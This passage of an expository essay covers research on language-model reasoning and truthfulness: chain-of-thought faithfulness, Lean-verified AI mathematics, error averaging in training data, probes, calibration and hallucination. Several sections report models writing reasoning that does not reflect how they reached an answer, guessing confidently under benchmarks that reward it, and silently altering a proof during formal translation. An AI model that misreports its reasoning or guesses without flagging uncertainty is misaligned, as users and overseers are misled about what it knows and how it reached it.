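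More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how the model is trained. The curriculum paper claims that a model trained on a suitable course of problems can solve some that its base model could not, even with many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares rival explanations by intervening on one trained model's base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make", which fits neither the view that training teaches a whole new method nor the view that it adds nothing.

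### The Illusion of Thinking

If small mistakes add up, accuracy should fall steeply as problems require more steps. In June 2025, researchers at Apple, including Mirzadeh of the GSM-Symbolic study, reported such a fall in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.

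The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

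Critics objected to the design. The models lost marks for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of characters cannot cross in a boat for three. The largest Hanoi puzzles required more moves than the models had room to list. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete 1,023 of them without a mistake only 36% of the time, so a collapse can result from occasional slips rather than from lacking the procedure. Some models could also write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs.

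The unsolvable puzzles should be left out. Lack of room in the output explains the failures on 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, but not those on 10. Occasional mistakes could explain the failures on 10, but anyone who thinks the models had mastered the procedure must still explain why they wrote less as the puzzles got harder. One suggestion is that they stopped because listing thousands of moves seemed pointless, and some outputs do break off with a remark that the pattern continues. If so, the failures are evidence about the models' willingness to continue and tell us little about their ability to reason.

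The collapse is not a fixed limit of reasoning models. If Sonnet 5.5 had made independent mistakes on one swap in 1,000, it would have had less than a 1% chance of getting all five of Lee's longest documents right. Room swaps are easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, since the document supplies every move and the model only has to apply it.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Millière and Buckner warn that the steps in a model's chain of thought do not always help to determine the ones that follow, unlike the lines of a proof that a person works out on paper. They cite work by Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues, who found that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. In some cases, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. In one experiment, small transformers learned to find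 paths through mazes from examples that paired each maze with the search steps for a different maze.

When reasoning models are trained with a program that checks only the final answer, a chain of thought with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one. Training then makes every token in that chain more probable, including the errors. People assume that a model's answer depends on the steps it writes out, and that those steps are explicit enough for someone else to reach the same answer from them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates these two assumptions and tests the second by giving the steps to another model and asking it to predict the answer. As its title indicates, rewarding right answers does not guarantee that either assumption holds.

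This evidence shows that a chain of thought is not always a record of how the model got its answer, but the steps can still contribute to that answer. In the cups task, a chain too long for the network to replace with a single pass has to carry the positions from one step to the next for the model to do better than one that writes nothing. The positions need not be in a form that people can read, since a model could in principle use "hmm" for one arrangement and "wait" for another. A chain that looks like nonsense may therefore contain real computation, and a sensible one may have been written to go with an answer that the model reached in some other way, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59.

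Checking the steps is easier than producing them, since a checker can examine all of them at once. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that a network can do this in one pass if each step is small. But if the writer has left out a part that takes many sequential steps, the network cannot check in one pass whether that part is right. Mathematicians avoid the problem by requiring a proof with no gaps and checking it with a conventional program, which can take as many steps as it needs.

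### Machine-checked mathematics

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI models ten research problems whose solutions had never been published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models, among them Gemini 3.0 Deepthink and GPT-5.2 Pro, offered a confident proof for every problem, but experts found that only two held up. At that time, an apparent proof from a model was weak evidence that it had found a real one.

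On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to the model's proof, they do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough.

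OpenAI accompanied many of the manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no axioms of its own, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof, or how. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means.

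Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that Lean can accept a formal proof even when the English proof it was translated from is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty English proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without being asked to, and Lean accepted the result.

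Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper claims to control the size of a function by using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, which makes it a weaker claim with a different proof. They say that the paper's proof has not been verified in Lean, not that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

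Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical English into Lean faithfully in every case, because resolving the ambiguities in the English is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't estimate how often translations of actual papers go wrong. The examples are better evidence for that.

Most of the October results lack even this protection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others a day after publishing them, because a sign error in one had invalidated the other two, which depended on it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked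 at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The errors found so far are a minimum, since few people have had time to read the manuscripts.

Readability is a separate problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A proof that no expert can follow may establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone grasp how the facts are connected, and that grasp is what people often mean by understanding.

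It is also hard to tell how much of the work the model did by itself. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the problems the model failed to solve. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. On 26 October, the company announced further results, including a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examines it, so nobody else can assess the claim yet.

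The results verified by Lean, a proof checker, count against the view that a model's written steps only resemble reasoning. Floridi and colleagues say that language models propose explanations but do not test them, and that adding another system to do the testing only proves their point. Lean is such a system, but it can only accept or reject the steps it receives. A random series of steps would practically never prove a difficult theorem, so something had to choose steps that led to a proof. If the problem was open and nobody supplied the argument, the model could not have copied it from its training text. The model may have discarded many failed attempts along the way, as mathematicians also do.

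### What counts as an inference

A valid proof does not show that its author reasoned. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that to infer a conclusion, a person must take her premises to support it and draw it for that reason, a requirement he called the Taking Condition. Someone who believes that the wiring is faulty and then thinks that the house is at risk has made an inference only if she sees the first as a reason for the second. Millière and Buckner point out that language models cannot reason on such demanding accounts if they have no beliefs, however good their proofs are.

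A model's chain of thought may include the words "this follows because", but writing them is not the same as registering that the premises support the conclusion. Training rewards those words when they occur in solutions that reach the right answer, whether or not anything in the model registers that support. It would be better evidence if the model dropped its conclusion after finding a flaw in a step the conclusion depended on, but kept it when the flaw was in an unnecessary step.

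The condition also raises problems for human reasoning. Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until someone adds the premise that these premises support it. He then asks for another such premise, and so on without end. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means having one more belief, a reasoner seems to face the same regress. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists also reject accounts with this condition because they exclude unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

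The alternatives define inference by the kind of process involved. One holds that inference is distinguished by what Shea calls rule-governed computation, as opposed to content-specific association. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require a bare inferential transition to work on representations with parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and to follow a logical rule that leads from truths to truths. Buckner's standard is less demanding, and he counts some flexible behaviour in animals as inference even if it relies on similarity and rules of thumb rather than logic.

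Written steps make it easier for a model to meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement about format, because a chain of thought consists of sentences. But their account also requires each step to produce the next by a logical rule for the chain to count as inference, and the experiments on invalid steps show that written steps may not do this. A model that records where the cups are after every swap and uses each record to find the next comes close, although its rule is about positions rather than logic. On Shea's distinction, its procedure is general if it works equally well with coins, keys and words the model has never seen.

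Lean is an awkward case for the less demanding accounts of reasoning. It applies the rules of logic without exception to any subject and works on expressions with a sentence-like structure, so it seems to meet even Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard. Yet few people would say that it reasons about fluids when it checks a proof about them. Someone who agrees with them can conclude that Boghossian was right to require more than correct steps. Another possible reply is that Lean doesn't choose which inferences to make when it checks a proof, whereas a model searching for a proof has to choose them before it is clear whether the argument will succeed.

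## Why a model trained on contradictory text often gives the true answer

A program can check a formal proof, but not most of the answers people want from a language model. Writers contradict one another about history, medicine and law, and nothing in pretraining indicates which of them are right. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so if 40% of the texts on some question are right, a perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of only 40%. Yet models are often more accurate than the texts they learned from, which is puzzling.

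### Scattered and shared errors

Part of the explanation is that the true answer can be the most common one even when most texts are wrong. Suppose that 40% of the texts about a bridge correctly say that it opened in 1932, and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong years. 1932 is then four times as common as any other year, so a system that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time. If the other 60% all give the same wrong year, perhaps because their writers copied it from one encyclopedia, the probability of 1932 is still 40%, but the system will pick the wrong year every time.

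A system doesn't have to choose between sampling from the learned probabilities and always picking the top answer. A setting called the temperature, T, covers the range between them. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the chance that it answers "1932" changes like this:

| Temperature | Six different errors | One shared error |
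|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

This is closely related to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, make their mistakes independently and each have a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. When 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With more than two answers, the right one can win even if most voters are wrong, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other answer.

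The theorem assumes that writers reach their answers independently. A hundred writers who copied a date from the same encyclopedia provide no more evidence than the encyclopedia does, but they add a hundred texts to the training data.

### Models that outplay the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters (weights) to predict the next move in human games from a public website. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data included neither the players' ratings nor the rules of chess. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program set to three levels of strength.

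With the temperature close to 0, the first two models played at roughly a 1,500 level, well above anyone they had learned from. A weak player may choose reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a good move can still be the most common one in each position. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. The lower temperature therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing a few serious mistakes.

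Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting where all players contribute equally, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes extra mistakes at random, while players rated 1,500 tend to have the same weaknesses. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the third model's training games than in the other two sets, although a comparison of three datasets cannot rule out other explanations. The researchers add that their results show a model removing errors but give no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

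Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts. For each remaining fact, an expert believed a randomly chosen falsehood of the right kind, such as the wrong country. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on texts generated from these experts' beliefs. When the model gave its most probable answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability (a temperature of 1), it did little better than a single expert.

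Real people often hold the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, but the true answer can still be the most common one in the text if those who know it write about it more. Suppose 10 lawyers know the answer to a legal question and 90 other people share the same wrong belief. If everyone writes one text, the wrong answer appears 90 times and the right one 10 times. If each lawyer writes 20 texts and the others still write one, the right answer appears 200 times and the wrong one 90 times. In a second set of simulations, models became highly accurate when there were enough experts and the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. How much this helps on a real subject depends on whether the people who write most about it are the ones who know it.

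### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

A system that picks the most probable answer will be right when the right answer is the most common one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines whether training also favours the truth when right and wrong texts are equally common. It uses small transformers trained from scratch and makes no claims about commercial models.

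The main training set contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra, including equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. For example, a solution might reduce 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

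Researchers usually test for a preference by checking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This is misleading when a problem can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of ten possible errors will occur. It will give the correct solution 50% and each error 5%, and so win every comparison without favouring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could have made:

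share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error₁) + P(error₂) + …]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

With random errors, the share of the truth was 59.0% in models of 86 million parameters. On the same problems, the correct solution came out ahead in the usual test 87.4% of the time, so most of that apparent preference arose because the errors were scattered. A second training set, in which each problem had either a right or a wrong solution, gave 59.4% at the same size. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main set, with shares from 18.6% to 44.1%. But the measure is biased against small models, because they give some probability to errors they have never seen. In a related test, the training text contained no false solutions, so the share should have been 100%. The smallest model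 scored only 64.1%, while the models of 86 million parameters scored 99.7%.

The measure could instead overstate a model's preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50%, the listed errors 35% and other wrong strings 15%. Because the measure leaves out the other wrong strings, the correct solution's share would be 50/85, or about 59%, even though correct and wrong answers were equally likely. Krestnikov concedes that the tests on error-free text do not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions. The result is therefore tentative evidence of a modest preference for the truth.

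### Errors that follow a rule

With the main consistent false rules, even this modest preference disappeared. Models of up to 86 million parameters gave the true solution a higher probability than the false one in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. The share fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was again close to 50%.

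Frequency had a strong effect on the smallest models. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% of solutions followed it, they did so in 90% of comparisons. By contrast, when each problem had one correct solution and four different random errors, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 36% share, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

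When errors were consistent, models also failed to favour the truth in ordinary prose. Krestnikov made false versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing each name with the same substitute throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of both versions favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem by a fixed amount and left the rest of the solution correct. The truth had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest models, so consistency alone does not determine whether a false rule survives. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

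In another experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. Every condition compared the truth with the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem, but used a different method to choose among them for the training text. When the choice was random, the truth's share was 55% to 57% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, the models could learn the pattern, and the truth's share fell to between 43% and 45%. For instance, the wrong product might be 7 too high whenever that number ended in 3. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the truth's share was about 49%.

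This supports the idea that a model gives more weight to errors it can predict. But the models did not prefer the false system. The true answer still had a share of about 65% when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected. The lower overall share might instead reflect less confidence in the correct solution, and the saved results cannot distinguish the two explanations. The models in the random and learnable conditions also trained on different problems.

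The title of Krestnikov's paper comes from a hypothesis that these experiments failed to confirm. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour the truth for this reason, and more strongly when the false system takes more space to describe. The main evidence was that accuracy on the usual test rose from 47% to 79% when the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one. But the true answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Accuracy rose because the false probability was divided between two answers. In another experiment, a false rule used a table of up to 64 constants, and making the table longer did not increase the true answer's share either. Krestnikov withdrew the claim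 and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

### Recognising reliable writers

In these experiments, nothing in a problem indicated whether a right or a wrong solution would follow. Ordinary text usually gives some indication. A medical textbook and a website selling miracle cures differ in vocabulary, tone and the other claims they make. A model that predicts text well has to use such differences, because they affect what comes next:

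P(answer | text) = Σ P(kind of writer | text) × P(answer | kind of writer)

The probability of an answer is a sum over the kinds of writer who could have produced the text. Suppose that 40% of writers are careful and get a fact right 90% of the time, while the others get it right 10% of the time and all make the same error when wrong. Then only 42% of statements about the fact are true, and the most common answer is wrong. But if the text so far makes it 95% likely that the writer is careful, the probability of the true answer rises to 86%.

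*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group together writers who are truthful about different subjects, forming a "truthful persona". A model that had learned this grouping could recognise a careful writer on medicine and expect the same writer to be right about history.

They first tested Alpaca, an existing language model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be true. It scored about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. The researchers then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. The share of true answers to other questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers. Training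 on false answers reduced the share to 10% or less. The questions covered unrelated facts, so learning the answer to one could not supply the answer to another. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not produce the improvement.

The model might also have learned something more superficial, which is to contradict the question. This would raise its score because many of the questions contain a false assumption and, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the correct answer is often "no". On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while training on false answers reduced it to 31%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make a model less truthful across subjects than that it can make one more truthful.

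In a second experiment with controlled training text, the researchers invented mathematical operators with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly chose one meaning of each to count as true. They then trained small transformers on equations by four imaginary writers. In one version, two writers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators. A probe was better at predicting whether the model's answer would be true in the first version, even for operators on which the probe had not been trained. The model could also use new writers' behaviour with some operators to predict their behaviour with others, but it did so much less consistently in the second version, which had no group of writers who were truthful across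 all operators.

Joshi and colleagues chose the true meanings at random, so nothing about the equations themselves could have distinguished truth from falsehood. The model learned which writers agreed with one another, and it would have learned to recognise a group of consistent liars just as well. In ordinary text, careful writers may be easier to recognise because they also share a style and a set of well-established facts, but someone who spreads falsehoods in that style could benefit from the same mechanism.

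### Probes for truth and conditions for belief

If a model sorts statements into true and false, a direction in its activations may correspond to truth. Several studies have trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" and found directions that separate the true statements from the false ones.

As Millière and Buckner report, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular probes on negations of the statements used to train them, and the probes did worse than chance. A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. A probe that responded to the familiar association between Paris and France but ignored the word "not" would also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, so it would get every original statement right and every negation wrong. Scores below chance therefore suggest that the probes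 had learned a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive statement of a kind common on Wikipedia.

This result does not show that the models had no representation of truth, since the probes could have missed it. Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that there are two directions, one that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and another that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on positive statements cannot tell these directions apart, but one trained on both kinds can. In 2025, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used a one-layer transformer to show how a direction for truth could arise from predicting text. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements, a model can predict the next one better if it represents whether the previous ones were true. This resembles the idea of a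 truthful persona.

A direction that separates true from false statements is still not necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state should generally track the truth. Individual beliefs can be false, but a state unrelated to the truth would not be a belief.
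- Coherence: it should respect the logical relations between statements. A model that represents "the bridge opened in 1932" as true should represent its negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on medicine.
- Use: the model should use the state to produce its output, as with a world model.

The probes that failed on negations did not meet the coherence requirement. A direction learned from text that repeats a misconception could fail the accuracy requirement. According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that current methods do not meet the full standard.

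Models also give different answers when a question is reworded, which makes it harder to attribute stable beliefs to them. If the account of truthful personas is right, we should expect some of this instability. When a question is worded as a conspiracy theorist might word it, the model becomes more likely to answer as such a person would, even if it has the information needed to give the true answer.

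### Calibration

A belief can also come in degrees. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of them. Likewise, a model is calibrated if answers to which it assigns a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on a quarter of all days, a forecaster who always says "25%" is calibrated but not very useful.

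Pretraining tends to produce a related kind of calibration, in which the model's probabilities match the frequencies in text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens. Suppose a trained model gives too much probability to statements whose probability is above a certain threshold. Multiplying those probabilities by a number slightly below 1, and raising the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Training finds changes that reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this one should not keep a large mismatch.

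A model that matches its training text is also calibrated about the truth if that text is accurate. But if 60% of texts repeat the same wrong date, the model can match them perfectly while assigning a 60% probability to the error.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in 2023 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not reward a model for matching the text, so it does not require the model to stay calibrated.

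Multiple-choice tests avoid a problem with open questions, which is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model can output that a bridge opened "in 1932", "in the early 1930s" or "a year after 1931", and the probability of any one of these phrases is not the model's confidence in the fact. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whom Millière and Buckner cite, consider this problem intractable. They also reject two other measures of confidence. A confidence figure that the model generates is itself sampled text and can vary, and counting the answers to a repeated question gives results that depend on the sampling temperature.

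### Facts that appear only once

A vote among writers can work only if more than one of them has stated the fact. An obscure person's date of birth may appear in a single obituary, and no rule lets a model work it out from other facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that pretraining leads models to invent facts of this kind, even if every statement in the training text is true. Such plausible inventions are called hallucinations.

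The proof uses a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements about birthdays in a body of text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear in the text.

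A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays that don't appear in its training data, since such statements are part of the language it imitates. But the training data doesn't show which of these dates are correct. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For facts with no pattern to them, they proved that with a probability of at least 99%,

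err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model gives wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The error rate is at least the singleton rate minus any miscalibration and two small corrections, one for the number of possible wrong answers and one for the size of the training set. For birthdays, |E| is 364. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The researchers also proved that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate,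 so the bound cannot be much higher.

The theorem does not apply to every kind of falsehood. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 follows from a rule, so a model can answer correctly without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala also point out that most academic articles appear many times in text, on their authors' websites and in other people's references, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent articles. A limited capacity to store titles is one possible cause.

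The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of how people write, because they rarely admit ignorance so often. The bound includes the term δ because a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, which post-training could teach it to do.

### Why guessing survives post-training

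In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such guesses persist because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that gives a date with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while one that answers "I don't know" scores none. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one might give partial credit.

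They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. The expected score is positive only if the chance of being right is above 90%. This arithmetic shows that current tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from optimizing for those tests. Finding out would require training similar models under both scoring rules.

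DeepSeek-V3's three dates also show how scattered errors can help users. When a model has no information about a birthday, its guesses are likely to differ between attempts, but it usually gives the same answer each time about a well-documented fact. Researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. The method works less well for a misconception that many writers share, because the model may give the same false answer every time.

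## When a model repeats common opinion instead

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model may repeat this mistake because so many writers have made it, and a vote among writers cannot correct an error they share. It may also do so because the user has just made the mistake, even if it would otherwise have answered correctly. These two causes are hard to tell apart when the user's mistake is common, but easier when it is unusual. If a user is convinced that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, a model that agrees is following her rather than common opinion, which places the tower in Paris.

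Other questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, have no agreed answer. A model that gives the majority view on these has not made a factual error, though one can still ask why it gives that view.

### Questions that tempt people into error

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on 38 subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that the model has not learned well enough from its training text. GPT-3, for example, answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, which is 152,643. A model that learned the text better should make fewer such mistakes. The second reason is that the text itself often contains the false answer, in which case better learning should make the model give that answer more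 often. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods.

The best model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Within each family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

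The mirror example also shows a weakness of the measure, which counted an answer as truthful if it contained no false statement. A model could therefore get full marks by answering "No comment" every time. Small models did well partly because their answers contained so little information. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of a human participant's. The human score comes from that one person, who could look things up on the internet, so it does not show how many people hold these misconceptions.

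The researchers also chose the questions with GPT-3 in mind. They tested their first batch on it, dropped the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380. GPT-3's low score is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is a poor guide to how often it would be wrong on ordinary questions. It is harder to explain by selection why larger models scored lower than smaller ones, because the same pattern appeared in other families of models. As a check, the researchers wrote questions with the same grammatical form that did not involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on those.

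These scores describe models from 2021 or earlier, nearly all of which lacked the kind of post-training today's assistants receive. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on them. It may also score well just by contradicting the questions, as Joshi and colleagues pointed out. TruthfulQA is still good evidence that a model can become less truthful as it gets better at predicting text, but it is a poor measure of how truthful current assistants are.

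### Wrong answers that are more famous than the right one

A model can also choose a wrong answer only because the name is familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured the fame of every answer by how often people viewed its Wikipedia page. They then made several versions of each question, changing only the wrong answers. One version used three wrong answers picked at random, another used three that were more famous than the right answer, and a third used three that were less famous. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici.

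On one set of questions, the correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen option averaged −0.86 across 22 open models when all the wrong options were more famous than the right one. With random wrong options it was −0.23. Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that models favour famous answers, but even a program that guessed at random would show a strong negative correlation in the first case, because every mistake would mean choosing a more famous option.

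Changes in accuracy are more informative, because the design does not determine them in advance. The table gives the percentage of right answers to 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | More famous wrong options | Less famous wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
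| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Three of the small models scored about the same when the wrong options were famous, and Gemma scored slightly better. The researchers suggest that famous names often have little to do with the question, which makes them easier to rule out. This might have offset a tendency to pick famous names, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did.

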